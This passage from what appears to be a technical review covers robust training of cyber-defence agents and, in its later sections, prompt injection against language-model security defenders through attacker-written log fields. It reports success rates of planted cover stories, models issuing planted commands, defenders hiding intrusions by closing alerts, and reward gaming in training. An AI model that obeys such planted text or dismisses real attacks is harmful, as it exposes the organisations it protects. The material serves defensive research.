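| RADIAL, which favours the same action for similar inputs | 28.55 | 2.42 |
| WocaR, which improves the worst case | 21.49 | 6.15 |
| RAD-DRN | 24.85 | 22.65 |
| RAD-PPO | 21.01 | 20.59 |

Without an attack, all the agents scored about 22. Another highway attack, which struck only at chosen moments, cut RADIAL's score to 4.16 even though only 5% of attempts changed its action. RAD-CHT still scored 20.1 when 60% of attempts changed its action. A test of a cyber defender should therefore measure what happens to the network as well as how often false readings change the defender's action.

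Regret-based training appears not to have been tested on a cyber defender in any published work, and the choice of reward could be an obstacle. RAD-DRN did less well in the game *Pong*, where its score fell from 21 to 14 under attack. Belaire and colleagues explain that regret is harder to learn when rewards are sparse or similar for every action, and the rewards that worked well for Bates and colleagues are sparse. RAD-PPO's score fell only to 20.1 in *Pong*, so it would be the better version to try first.

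### The price on clean data and the limits of the trained range

Robust training sometimes lowers performance when nobody is attacking. Without an attack, RAD-PPO scored 4,426 on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, about a fifth less than ordinary PPO's 5,566. On two other simulated robots, it scored higher than ordinary PPO.

Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) report one of the few measurements for cyber defenders in *The MAL Simulator*. They trained one PPO defender on accurate readings and another on readings with random errors. These errors gave each observable attack step a 1% chance per time step of a false positive if the attacker had not performed it, or a false negative if the attacker had. They then tested both defenders, and a simple rule that acted on every alert, on a larger network. Scores closer to zero are better.

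| Defender | Accurate readings | 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | −6,147 | −61,653 |
| Trained on accurate readings | −6,501 | −62,453 |
| Trained on 1% errors | −9,614 | −60,355 |
| Does nothing | −81,009 | −81,336 |

Training on errors made the average cost 48% higher on accurate readings and only 3% lower on faulty ones. On these figures, it lowers the overall average cost only if more than about 60% of episodes contain errors. Real networks can easily meet that condition because errors are normal there, but the cost remains very high. The tests ran for at least 500 steps, long enough for more than 99% of the attack steps that had not been performed to produce at least one false alert. A defender that acts on every false alert will eventually disable much of the network.

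The 1% rate was also lower than the rate on the network they were modelling, where they estimated false positives at 1.7% per attack step without users and 3.3% with them. They did not test the trained defender at those higher rates. The real network also had more errors on machines in the user section than elsewhere. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) used a virtualised version of that network and found that all the automated defenders it tested handled false alerts worse than five human operators did.

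Random errors are a poor substitute for the inner step of adversarial training. Han and colleagues found that random changes to readings were ineffective as an attack on their defenders, while deliberately chosen changes did severe damage. A defender that has learned to tolerate random errors may never have seen the combinations of errors that an attacker would choose.

Conversely, an agent trained against a learned attacker can do badly when its readings change at random. Belaire and colleagues tested one such agent, PA-ATLA-PPO, on random changes, and its score fell from 3,449 to 1,564 on one simulated robot and from 6,289 to 3,414 on another, HalfCheetah. RAD-PPO lost less than 2% on both. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) likewise warns that training against known attackers leaves an agent vulnerable to new ones. Its method estimates the true state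 from the readings, and would suit a network defender that can compare several sources.

Another safeguard is to limit what a misled defender can do. In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the defender must gather evidence before it takes a disruptive action, and a second, more conservative policy challenges its proposals. This could prevent many unnecessary shutdowns. It offers less protection when the extra evidence comes from the same compromised host, and does little about false negatives, which lead the defender to propose no action.

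An engineer can find where a defender's robustness ends by testing it with falsification limits below and above the one used in training. If the agent trained with up to two false positives and two false negatives per step, the test should cover zero to four of each, with the falsified hosts selected both at random and deliberately. The results with no falsification show how much the training reduces performance on clean data, and those with three or four show whether performance declines gradually or collapses just beyond the trained range.

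## Training against a changing set of attackers

A defender can also fail when every reading is accurate, if the intruder follows a plan that did not come up in training. Most of the defenders described so far trained against one or two scripted attackers. Learning adjusts a policy only in the situations that arise during training, so a defender gets no practice against plans that its training attackers never try.

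### How a defender overfits to one attacker

Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *PoolFlip*, turned FlipIt, a game about stealthy takeovers, into a training environment where the harm from overfitting is easy to calculate. An attacker and a defender compete for a resource, such as a server, over 100 steps. At each step, a player can do nothing, spend 1 point to check who owns the resource, or spend 2 points to take ownership by "flipping" it. The owner gains 1 point per step. A player learns of the other's flips only by checking or flipping, and if both flip at once, the current owner keeps the resource.

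If the attacker flips every four steps, a defender that flips at exactly the same moments never loses the resource and earns 100 − (25 × 2) = 50. When Cadet and colleagues trained a defender against this attacker alone, it averaged 46.5, so its timing was nearly perfect. But a defender that always flips one step too early holds the resource for one step in four and earns 25 − 50 = −25, which is less than it would earn by never acting.

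The same thing happens in CybORG. Farooq and Kunz (2025), in *Combining Supervised and Reinforcement Learning to Build a Generic Defensive Cyber Agent*, trained one PPO defender against B-line and another against Meander. Against each attacker, the defender trained on it did significantly better than the other defender. The two scripted attackers choose exploits in the same way and differ only in how they search the network, so even a modest change in the attacker's strategy can defeat a defender trained against only one attacker.

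The two attackers call for different responses. One agent that Kiely and colleagues examined placed many copies of a single type of decoy against B-line, but against Meander it spread its decoys widely and restored more machines. A single policy can therefore learn both responses if its training rewards them.

### Mixing attackers in fixed proportions

The simplest remedy is to draw a different attacker for each training episode. The effect depends on how often each attacker is drawn, as an example with two defenders and two attackers shows. The numbers are the defenders' average scores.

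| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Defender 2 | 2 | 8 |

If the company picks one defender and the attacker responds to that choice, the company gets at least 0 with defender 1 and at least 2 with defender 2. As with honeypot placement, it can do better by choosing at random. If it uses defender 1 with probability p, it expects 10p + 2(1 − p) against attacker A and 8(1 − p) against attacker B. These are equal when p = 0.375, and the company then expects 5 against either attacker. This works only if the attacker can't find out which defender is running.

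Now suppose engineers train one defender on a fixed mixture in which attacker A appears in 90% of episodes. Defender 1 would average 9 and defender 2 would average 2.6, so training would favour defender 1. The company would then score 0 against an intruder who used plan B. Including an attacker in the mixture doesn't help much if it appears too rarely to affect what the defender learns.

Training on a mixture can also produce a third defender that identifies its opponent during the episode and adapts. If that defender scored 9 against A and 7 against B, it would guarantee at least 7 without any random choice. This is the main reason to train one policy on several attackers instead of keeping a specialist for each.

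*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) uses a fixed mixture. The attacker switches with probability 0.5 between the usual CAGE 2 targets and a set of database, front-end and authentication servers. Its targets vary, but it does not try to mislead the defender.

### Why alternating training can go round in circles

Engineers can also train attackers instead of scripting them. Meijer tested a finished defender by training an attacker against it. In alternating training, engineers then retrain the defender against that attacker, train another attacker against the retrained defender, and repeat. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) provided an early gym for training both sides together by adding learning defenders to Microsoft's simulator.

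In the two-by-two example, alternating training never settles:

1. Against attacker A, the best response is defender 1, which scores 10.
2. Against defender 1, the attacker's best response is B, which cuts the score to 0.
3. Against attacker B, the best response is defender 2, which scores 8.
4. Against defender 2, the attacker's best response is A, which cuts the score to 2.

The next defender is defender 1 again. Every round improves on the latest opponent, but whenever the engineers stop, their defender guarantees either 0 or 2.

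Training a neural network against a new opponent can also overwrite what it learned about an old one. Farooq and Kunz retrained their B-line specialist against Meander and their Meander specialist against B-line. The original specialists had combined scores against both attackers of −140.88 and −122.96, where closer to zero is better. The retrained agents scored −151.33 and −198.75, both worse than either original specialist. Farooq and Kunz conclude that the agents had forgotten their original opponents.

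In the earlier *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2025) tried to avoid dependence on one opponent by letting two attackers learn alongside the defender. They extended Yawning Titan, the abstract gym that Bates and colleagues also used. The ransomware attacker aimed to control at least 80% of the network. The other, modelled on an advanced persistent threat (APT), a patient and well-resourced intruder, aimed to steal data from one valuable machine.

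The researchers trained a specialist defender against each of the two attackers, and two more defenders against both, with the attacker chosen at random each round. One of these mixed defenders had a single policy, and the other was hierarchical, with a manager network that regularly chose between two lower-level policies.

On networks of 50 nodes, the mixed defenders earned higher average rewards than the specialists but still lost most games. The hierarchical defender won an average of 17.6% of its games across the two attackers, and the single policy won 17.25%. No defender won more than 4.6% of its games against the APT attacker. Galinkin and colleagues blame this partly on the simulated detector, which caught 60% of malicious activity and wrongly flagged 10% of benign activity.

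Average reward made the hierarchical defender look better than it was. Its mean reward was 383, but the mean of the middle half of its results was −370. A win was worth 5,000 points, so occasional wins outweighed the usual defeats. Galinkin and colleagues call an agent trained on both attackers "robust", but their results support only the weaker claim that this training works better on average than training on one attacker. The attackers had the same actions and differed only in their goals. The false alarms were random, not chosen by an attacker to mislead the defender.

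### Keeping a pool of opponents

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, avoids the cycle by keeping earlier policies. The loop works as follows:

1. Start with a small pool of attackers and a small pool of defenders, which can be scripts.
2. Run every defender against every attacker and record the average scores in a table.
3. Use the table to give each policy a probability. The rule for doing this, called the meta-strategy solver, might calculate a Nash equilibrium or simply give every policy the same probability.
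4. Train a new defender against attackers drawn with these probabilities, and a new attacker against defenders drawn the same way.
5. Add the new policies to the pools and return to step 2. Stop when new policies barely improve on the existing mixtures.

Suppose the pools start with defender 1 and attacker A. The best new attacker against defender 1 is B. The solver then puts all of the attackers' probability on B, because defender 1 is still the only defender in the pool, and the best new defender against B is defender 2. The table is now complete, and the equilibrium probabilities are 0.375 for defender 1, 0.625 for defender 2 and 0.5 for each attacker. Neither side can improve on the expected score of 5, so the loop stops. Alternating training found the same four policies but discarded each one when it found the next.

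The guarantee applies to the mixture of defenders, so a company that deploys only the newest policy can lose it. Against an even mixture of A and B, defenders 1 and 2 both average 5, so a newly trained defender might play exactly like defender 1, which scores 0 against B. To keep the guarantee, the company has to draw its defender from the whole pool. Because it can't know when an intrusion begins, it would need to redraw regularly and in secret. An intruder who watches the defender respond for long enough may still work out which policy is running.

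The guarantee also depends on how well the learning algorithm searches for new attackers. If it fails to find a strong attack, the loop may stop early and report an equilibrium between weak policies. Each extra round requires a full training run for each side and games between the new policies and every policy already in the pools.

### What Flip-PSRO achieved in PoolFlip

Cadet and colleagues adapted PSRO to their takeover game as Flip-PSRO. In their main experiment, only the defender learned, and the pool had five scripted attackers. One flipped every four steps, another flipped in bursts of three, and a third became more likely to flip the longer it waited. The other two checked the resource every four steps and, if they had lost it, retook it either immediately or after a delay.

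After each of 200 rounds of training, the algorithm measured how well the defender did against every attacker and adjusted how often each one appeared. Two versions counted a game as a win if the defender owned the resource more than 50% or 70% of the time, respectively, and gave more training to the attackers that were harder to beat. The softmax function set the probability of each attacker appearing, making it proportional to e (about 2.7) raised to the power of that attacker's difficulty score. If the scores run from 0 to 1, the hardest of five attackers can take up at most about 40% of training, so the defender keeps meeting the others. However, softmax doesn't calculate an equilibrium, and Flip-PSRO outputs only the latest policy, so Flip-PSRO lacks the guarantee described above.

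The comparison method, iterated best response, trained the defender against the five attackers one after another. The table shows average rewards, and higher numbers are better.

| Defender | Five training attackers | Seven unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| A separate specialist for each attacker | 40.0 | not reported |
| Flip-PSRO, 50% ownership target | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Flip-PSRO, 70% ownership target | 27.4 | 20.1 |
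| Flip-PSRO, equal probabilities | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Iterated best response | 23.2 | 14.2 |
| Best scripted defender | 13.8 | not reported |

Iterated best response scored 23.5 against its final opponent, close to the specialist's 23.7. Against its second opponent, the attacker that flips in bursts, it scored 9.2 compared with the specialist's 42.0. This fits the forgetting that Farooq and Kunz found in CybORG.

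The best version beat iterated best response by 7.9 points. Using a fixed mixture with equal probabilities accounts for 2.6 of those points, and adjusting the probabilities accounts for the other 5.3. The choice of target matters, though, because the version that aimed for 70% ownership did worse than the fixed mixture on unseen attackers.

The seven new attackers were unseen only in their timing, since all came from the same families as the training attackers. Most acted less often, which makes them easier to beat and probably explains why the best defender scored slightly higher on them than on its training pool. Against an attacker that flipped in bursts of six instead of three, that defender scored only 4.2. The defenders also still depended somewhat on the training rhythm. Cadet and colleagues found that they transferred best to attackers whose interval was a multiple of four, the interval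 used in training.

None of these scripted attackers tried to deceive the defender. The game hides takeovers, but a check always reveals the true owner, so an attacker cannot create a false reading. An attacker could still mislead the defender by acting at regular intervals until the defender relied on the pattern, then changing the interval.

The main experiment also left out the growing pool, which Cadet and colleagues tested separately by adding past versions of the defender as opponents. This is possible in PoolFlip because both sides have the same actions. The defender then performed worse against the scripted attackers. The penalty for checking was a tenth as large in this test, and the defender and its past versions reached a stalemate in which both sides kept checking and retaking the resource. Cadet and colleagues expect past versions to be more useful in games with more actions.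 Their results support adjusting the probabilities in a fixed pool but do not show that a growing pool makes a cyber defender more robust.

### Combining specialists into one defender

Farooq and Kunz tried to keep the specialists' skill without training one reinforcement learning agent on several attackers. For each attacker, they trained a PPO specialist, ran it against that attacker and recorded 10,000 pairs of observations and actions. They then shuffled both specialists' records together and used supervised learning to train a general defender that predicts which action a specialist would take. Shuffling matters because a network that sees all the B-line records first could forget them while learning from the Meander records.

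The best general defender used a variant of an autoencoder to compress each observation from 52 numbers to 18 before choosing one of the 145 actions. Its combined score against both attackers was −110.90, compared with −122.96 for the better specialist. It also beat a hierarchical defender that tried to identify the attacker and then used the matching specialist. That defender scored −117.60 when it misidentified the attacker 5% of the time and −127.43 at 20%.

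The general defender kept some of its advantage when the network changed. When Farooq and Kunz moved the attacker's entry point into the enterprise subnet, closer to the operational server, the general defender scored −123.24, while the specialists scored about −133 and −137. A simpler general defender, based on a support vector machine, scored even better, at −117.55.

In a later paper, *Adaptive Cyber Defense Through Hybrid Learning*, Farooq (2025) kept only the best 5% of 2,000 episodes as examples for supervised learning. The resulting specialists earned up to 23% more reward than those trained by reinforcement learning alone, and the general defender outperformed its baseline by about 18%. A general defender trained on all the episodes did worse than one trained on the best 5%. However, examples selected by score may include actions that would usually fail, because a good score can come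 from an attacker's bad luck as well as from good defence.

Neither paper includes the most useful comparison, a PPO defender trained on a random mixture of both attackers. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from supervised learning and how much from experience of both attackers. The pools contained only B-line and Meander, which take different routes through the network but don't try to deceive the defender. Neither paper tested an attacker that was absent from training.

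Imitation could be a particular problem against a deceptive attacker. If an intruder on a direct route made extra scans to look like Meander, the general defender would copy the Meander specialist's response, and nothing in its training records would show that the response was wrong. Engineers would need to train a specialist against the deceptive intruder and add that specialist's records to the training set.

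### A "red team" that does not attack

Adversarial training can also mean training a defender's own components to disagree. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes C-MADF, a system designed to defend against attackers who tamper with telemetry, the logs and measurements that security tools collect. Its threat model limits how far a measurement can change, what share of the channels the attacker controls, how long the attacker can delay a reading, and what share of the historical data is poisoned.

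The "red team" is the conservative policy that challenges the defender's proposals and earns rewards for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. When the two policies disagree too strongly, the system refers the decision to a person. The red team doesn't represent an intruder and never alters the telemetry, so there is no pool of attackers.

The cautious policy made a large difference in tests on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of recorded attacks and normal traffic from connected devices. The full system wrongly flagged 1.8% of benign cases, compared with 21.2% without the red policy and between 8.4% and 11.2% for three other detection methods. One caption refers to performance under telemetry tampering, but the description of the experiment includes no tampering with the test data. The results are therefore evidence of fewer false alarms on recorded traffic, but not of whether the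 system withstands the attacker it was designed for.

Even the 1.8% false-positive rate could be a burden in a real network. The reported precision and false-positive rate imply that about 86% of the test cases were attacks. If only one case in 1,000 were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, about 95% of the alarms would be false.

Engineers could apply standard adversarial training to perturbed telemetry by adding a third policy that chooses the tampering within the four limits and earns a reward when the defender acts wrongly. Successive versions of that policy could then form a PSRO pool, much as falsified readings can serve as training data for a single defender.

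### Adding deception to the pool

To prepare a defender for deception, the pool would need attackers with actions that change what the defender observes. One might copy files at the pace of a backup, another might trigger alerts on clean machines, and a third might imitate a different attacker's scans before changing course. If the gym includes these actions, PSRO can train new attackers to combine them in ways that the engineers did not anticipate. In a gym like PoolFlip, where checks are always accurate, attackers cannot learn to falsify them, however long they train.

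A very strong deceptive attacker, such as the one in FARLAND that imitated ordinary users, can also distort training. A solver that gives the most training to the hardest opponents would keep choosing that attacker even if the defender could not beat it, leaving less time to train against the others.

Cadet and colleagues tried another measure of difficulty that could help, the gap between the general defender's score and a specialist's against the same attacker. Suppose the specialists score −90 against an imitator and −20 against B-line, while the general defender scores −95 and −60. The gaps are 5 and 40, so training would concentrate on B-line, where the general defender has more room to improve. In PoolFlip, however, the defender trained with this measure did poorly against unseen variants. Engineers who use it should keep at least one deceptive attacker out of the pool and test the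 finished defender against it.

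## Training defenders built on language models

The defenders described so far receive numbers, such as one bit per host or a count of failed logins. A defender built on a large language model reads logs and alerts as text, reasons in text, and acts by calling tools, which are programs that search logs, isolate a host or reset a password. It can start without training in a gym because its general training data covered networks and attacks, but attackers write some of the text in those logs and alerts.

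When someone tries to log in to a public server, the log may record the username they typed. A web request leaves an address and a browser description, both of which the sender chooses. An attacker can use such fields to plant instructions for the model or a cover story, such as an innocent business reason for the activity. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* (security operations centre) lists the possible results: missed attacks, investigations of fake incidents, inconclusive analyses, and tool calls chosen by the attacker.

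This kind of deception needs very little access. An intruder usually needs root access to falsify a host's own reports, but Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, assume only that the attacker can send traffic to a public service. Signing logs doesn't prevent this, because the log accurately records what the attacker sent.

### Language models against reinforcement learning in CAGE 4

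Castro and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, used language models to control the blue agents in CAGE 4. At each step, a program turned the simulator's observation into a short text listing the agent's last action and its result, messages from the other blue agents, and any suspicious activity. The model replied with an action and a reason. If the program couldn't parse the reply, the agent did nothing for that step. The prompt described the model as a security expert and didn't mention a game or a reward.

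One study compared a team of five agents running GPT-4o-mini with a team running KEEP, a version of the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO that was among the best entries in the competition. Against several scripted attackers, the KEEP team averaged −493 and the GPT-4o-mini team −2,547.2, where closer to zero is better. A run took 45 seconds with KEEP, not counting its training time, and 78 minutes with GPT-4o-mini.

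The scores exaggerate the difference in skill. KEEP had trained on the reward, while the language model had no information about it. The prompt also left out the option of doing nothing, which KEEP used often. Each test had only two episodes, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025. But the model also made mistakes of its own, such as misreading which agent had sent a warning. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services, the score was worse with its team than with no defenders. None of the attackers could plant text in the observations, because the program wrote all of them.

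### How often planted text works

Pandey and Bhujang asked GPT-4o-mini to classify log entries, summarise them and recommend a response. Each test included 120 malicious entries, and they tried four kinds of planted text against four levels of defence. The middle column below gives the average success rates of these attacks. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the success rates if the attacker uses the most effective kind of text for each task.

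| Defence | Average over all kinds of text | Most effective kind for each task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted data | 17.3% | 43% |
| Marking plus a filter for suspicious wording | 13.2% | 26% |
| Marking plus a fixed set of answers | 11.8% | 30% |

The averages overstate how well the defences work, because two of the four kinds of planted text rarely or never worked. Direct orders to the model never changed a classification, but false claims of authority made an undefended model label 68% of malicious entries harmless. Marking the fields as untrusted cut this to 15%, but also limiting the model to a fixed set of answers raised it to 33%. Planted text can still influence which answer the model picks when the form of the answer is restricted.

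Summaries were the most vulnerable. Text that imitated the structure of a log succeeded 96% of the time without a defence and 38% with the fixed answers. Most of the misleading summaries left out the attack or played it down without calling it harmless, so a search for the word "benign" would have missed them.

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher rate. Attacks using planted text succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three commercial models, tested on a benchmark of 12,847 log entries. Combining input filters, stricter prompts and output checks reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still worked.

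The damage can be greater when the model can run commands. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models a debugging task and planted commands in the cloud logs they read. The test software intercepted every command before it could run. The share of trials in which a model issued the planted command ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Recognising planted text did not always keep a model from acting dangerously. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed it out in 71.9% of trials, yet issued some other dangerous command in 19.4%. Llama also issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so part of its problem was a general tendency to act. Shah identified dangerous commands with unvalidated text patterns, so the 19.4% and 44% figures are less certain than the counts of exact copies.

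An attacker may also want the defender to shut down healthy machines. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave models 15 steps to investigate an intrusion, with tools to isolate hosts, block domains and reset accounts. The first four models tested took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of episodes. Planted text that resembled ordinary security messages influenced their actions in 15% to 25% of cases, while obvious commands succeeded in at most 7%.

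Barnes later tested eight models in *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026). Newer models were not always safer. The realistic planted text worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 20% of cases, on Sonnet 4.6 in 42.5% and on Opus 4.6 in 45%.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

Engineers can train a language-model defender on examples of good responses. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025), for instance, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 68,000 pairs of instructions and answers. A model trained this way gets practice against planted text only if some of its examples contain such text. Engineers can instead train an attacker that looks for the defender's weaknesses.

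A student project at Stanford University in 2026 trained a defender built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The defender and an attacker trained against each other with PPO on four machines running real services in containers. At each step, a separate policy chose a machine and a tool, and the language model wrote the command. The attacker earned more reward for each further stage of the intrusion. The defender lost what the attacker gained, earned up to half a point for closing a vulnerability, and received a penalty for taking a service down.

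After training, the attacker stole credentials in 71% of episodes, up from 5% with an untrained model. The share of the defender's commands that ran without errors rose from 51% to 76%. This second increase is weak evidence of better defence, because the defender tended to repeat one reliable fix within an episode and did not address a wider range of problems than the untrained model.

The students concluded that gains depend on careful reward design and on the software around the model. They based this on a series of failures. When valid commands earned a larger bonus, the attacker ran scans repeatedly to collect it. When stolen credentials earned a bonus, it stole them and stopped. With almost no positive rewards, the models began to write broken commands. These failures are useful warnings, but the main results come from one training run per configuration, and the students did not run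 a controlled comparison of the rewards. The attacker also had no direct incentive to mislead the defender.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained a defender specifically against planted instructions, although its tasks were everyday ones such as banking, shopping and travel. The attacker could plant several messages during a task and adapt each one to the defender's earlier reactions. Training had three stages:

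1. The attacker learned from examples of successful attacks.
2. Attacker and defender trained together with PPO, facing both current and earlier versions of each other, much as in PSRO. The defender earned 1 point for completing the task safely, lost 0.2 for failing it safely and lost 1 if the attack succeeded.
3. The trained attackers targeted two stronger models. The defender then learned to imitate runs in which those models completed the task safely.

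The table shows results for 1,187 attacked tasks, in which the attacker adapted its messages but did no further learning.

| Defender | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| PPO against fixed attack texts | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Stage 2, joint training | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| Stage 3, imitation | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Imitation reduced attack success the most, and it worked best after joint training. When the untrained model imitated runs recorded under fixed attack texts, attacks still succeeded 15.0% of the time. The rate fell to 6.0% when it instead imitated runs recorded under the trained attackers, and to 0.25% when the jointly trained defender imitated those runs.

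The defender also resisted many attacks it had not trained on. On the harder version of the InjecAgent benchmark, attack success fell from 22.7% to 2.0%. On AgentLAB, where GPT-5.4 wrote adaptive attacks, it fell only from 37.4% to 14.1%. The AgentLAB result is a better guide to unfamiliar attackers than the 0.2% in the main test, because the main test's attacker shared the defender's base model. *CoDeL* (2026) describes another way to train both sides together. Its training also includes cases without planted text, so that the defender practises on ordinary tool results.

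A security defender has a harder task than a shopping agent. Both can ignore instructions in a web page or a log, because their real instructions come from elsewhere. But a security defender has to use the information in its logs, and a cover story is false information. Learning to ignore planted instructions gives it little practice in checking whether an explanation is true.

### Rewards that teach a model to dismiss attacks

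In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a language model on security alerts and tested it on types of attack that were not in its training data. In a simulated company with 35 log sources, the model decided whether to close each alert as harmless or send it to an analyst.

The model, Qwen3-4B, was first trained on labelled alerts. Some versions were then trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others. The table shows how often each version wrongly closed an alert about a real attack.

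| Training | Familiar attack types | Unseen attack types |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through the labelled alerts | 11% | 36% |
| One pass, then GRPO (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% |
| Two passes through the labelled alerts | 2% | 13% |

The reward may explain why GRPO made the model worse. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing a real attack. It earned 0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst and nothing for sending a false alarm. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and sending it to an analyst earns 0.5p. Closing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.4. A model is likely to underestimate p for an unfamiliar attack, so it would close more of those. Canale treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because the model's stated confidence was the same for every answer and so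 couldn't be used to estimate p.

Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5 should lower the threshold to about 0.15. But in two runs, the model still closed 43% and 70% of the unseen attacks, compared with 57% and 68% under the original penalty. GRPO can cancel out a larger penalty because it rescales the rewards within each group of answers. If half the answers close an attack and half send it on, the rescaled scores are −1 and +1 whether the penalty is 1 or 5. Engineers who want to change the threshold should check the scores after rescaling.

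Barnes also trained Qwen3-4B, in this case to contain intrusions. A correct containment earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 0.5, so acting raised the model's expected score whenever it was more than one-third sure, ignoring a small penalty per step. Penalties were capped, so once the model reached the cap, further mistakes lost no more points. After training, the model took a wrong containment action in 70% of episodes. Planted text influenced its actions in 37.5% of episodes, even though each such action carried a 2-point penalty.

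Barnes gives no results for the same model before training, so we can't tell whether training helped. *frontier security agents lack restraint* proposes rewarding the model for checking trusted evidence before it acts. It also proposes introducing planted text in stages, starting with the most obvious.

### Limiting what the model can do

Engineers can also limit the damage a misled model can do. Shah recommends read-only tools where possible, human approval for any change, and a separate program that checks proposed commands. Telling the model not to make changes is less reliable than withholding the tool it would need to run commands. In Shah's tests, the instruction cut the rate at which seven of the eight models issued planted commands to below 2%, but Llama still issued them in 30% of trials.

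*Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* separates the model that proposes an action from a gate that can block it, turn it into a trial run or refer it to a person. Addington proposes a similar system, Agent-Lock, which cleans untrusted log fields and checks plans against asset records, access rights and approved changes. Addington proves that, under stated assumptions, an attacker who manipulates a single log cannot make the agent disrupt the most critical systems, but the proof doesn't cover attackers who can influence several logs.

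A read-only model can still hide an intrusion by closing the alert, so its ability to close alerts also needs limits. In Canale's full system, alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts. The model could close the others only if it reported a confidence of at least 0.9. Of the 127 attacks that the system detected, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25, and it cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

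Overlapping alerts contributed a lot to this success. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had triggered another alert that stayed open. In three newly generated simulations, the model hid four attacks by closing alerts.

The limits also helped against cover stories. An attacker that could rewrite its story after each failure hid 56% of the targeted attacks from a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, within eight attempts. A simpler version of the limits reduced this to 30%. For Gemini 4, the figure fell from 17% to 8%.

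Training can undermine a limit that depends on the model's stated confidence. The labelled examples for Qwen3-4B always gave a confidence of 0.9, so the trained model also gave 0.9 every time and always met the threshold. In the full system, the version trained with one pass hid 15 of the 25 attacks whose handling depended on its verdict. The GRPO version hid four, despite its poor results on unseen attack types, and the version trained with two passes hid none. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict and calibrating it on separate alerts, but did not test this.

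Permission limits can't make a defender better at recognising attacks. Canale's full system detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 17% of other attacks. Training might narrow that gap, and permission limits can contain the damage from the remaining mistakes.

No published experiment appears to have trained a security defender on cover stories and then tested it on kinds of story left out of training. Such a test should compare the same model before and after training, with and without permission limits. It should also count false alarms, because a model that sends every alert to an analyst would resist every cover story without saving the analysts any work.

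## Testing the defender against attackers that adapt

Few published tests of cyber defenders include an attacker that tries to beat the specific defender being tested. Engineers usually score a defender against the same one or two scripted attackers it trained on, which can hide serious weaknesses. The defender in Meijer's thesis almost never lost to either of its scripted attackers, but it won only 59.4% of episodes against an attacker trained to beat it.

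A better test has six steps:

1. Freeze the defender, so that every attacker faces the same policy.
2. Measure how it performs against an ordinary attacker that doesn't try to manipulate it.
3. Run it against scripted attackers that it did not meet in training.
4. Train new attackers against it, within a stated budget.
5. Report the average result, the worst case and the disruption to ordinary users.
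6. Repeat the test with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices.

### Freezing the defender and finding its normal score

Besides switching off learning, engineers have to decide how the defender will pick its actions, because most policies give each action a probability. KEEP, the graph-based CAGE 4 defender that Castro and colleagues compared with language models, normally picks at random according to those probabilities. Rice and colleagues measured an average score of −187.32 with this method, while the same network scored −552.22 when it always took the most probable action.

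The software around the network also affects a defender's score. In CAGE 4, restoring a machine takes five steps and removing an intruder takes three. If an agent receives another order while it is busy, the simulator discards the order without an error message, but still deducts a point if the order was a Restore. KEEP and H-MARL Expert, a hierarchical defender, both have a check that stops them from sending orders while busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL Expert's check, its score fell from −136.43 to −282.41, even though it carried out the same actions at every step. KEEP lost 99.58 points in the same test. A tester who connects a defender to new software could mistake a loss like this for the effect of an attack.

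The discarded orders can also distort tests of human supervision. Rice and colleagues wrote a scripted supervisor that saw which machines were compromised and ordered the defenders to restore them. When it sent orders immediately, KEEP's agents carried out 60.5% of them and H-MARL Expert's only 35.8%, which made H-MARL Expert look much harder to supervise. When the supervisor instead waited until an agent was free, scores against a harsh attacker improved by 172.7 points for KEEP and 316.3 for H-MARL Expert, and most of the apparent difference between the defenders disappeared.

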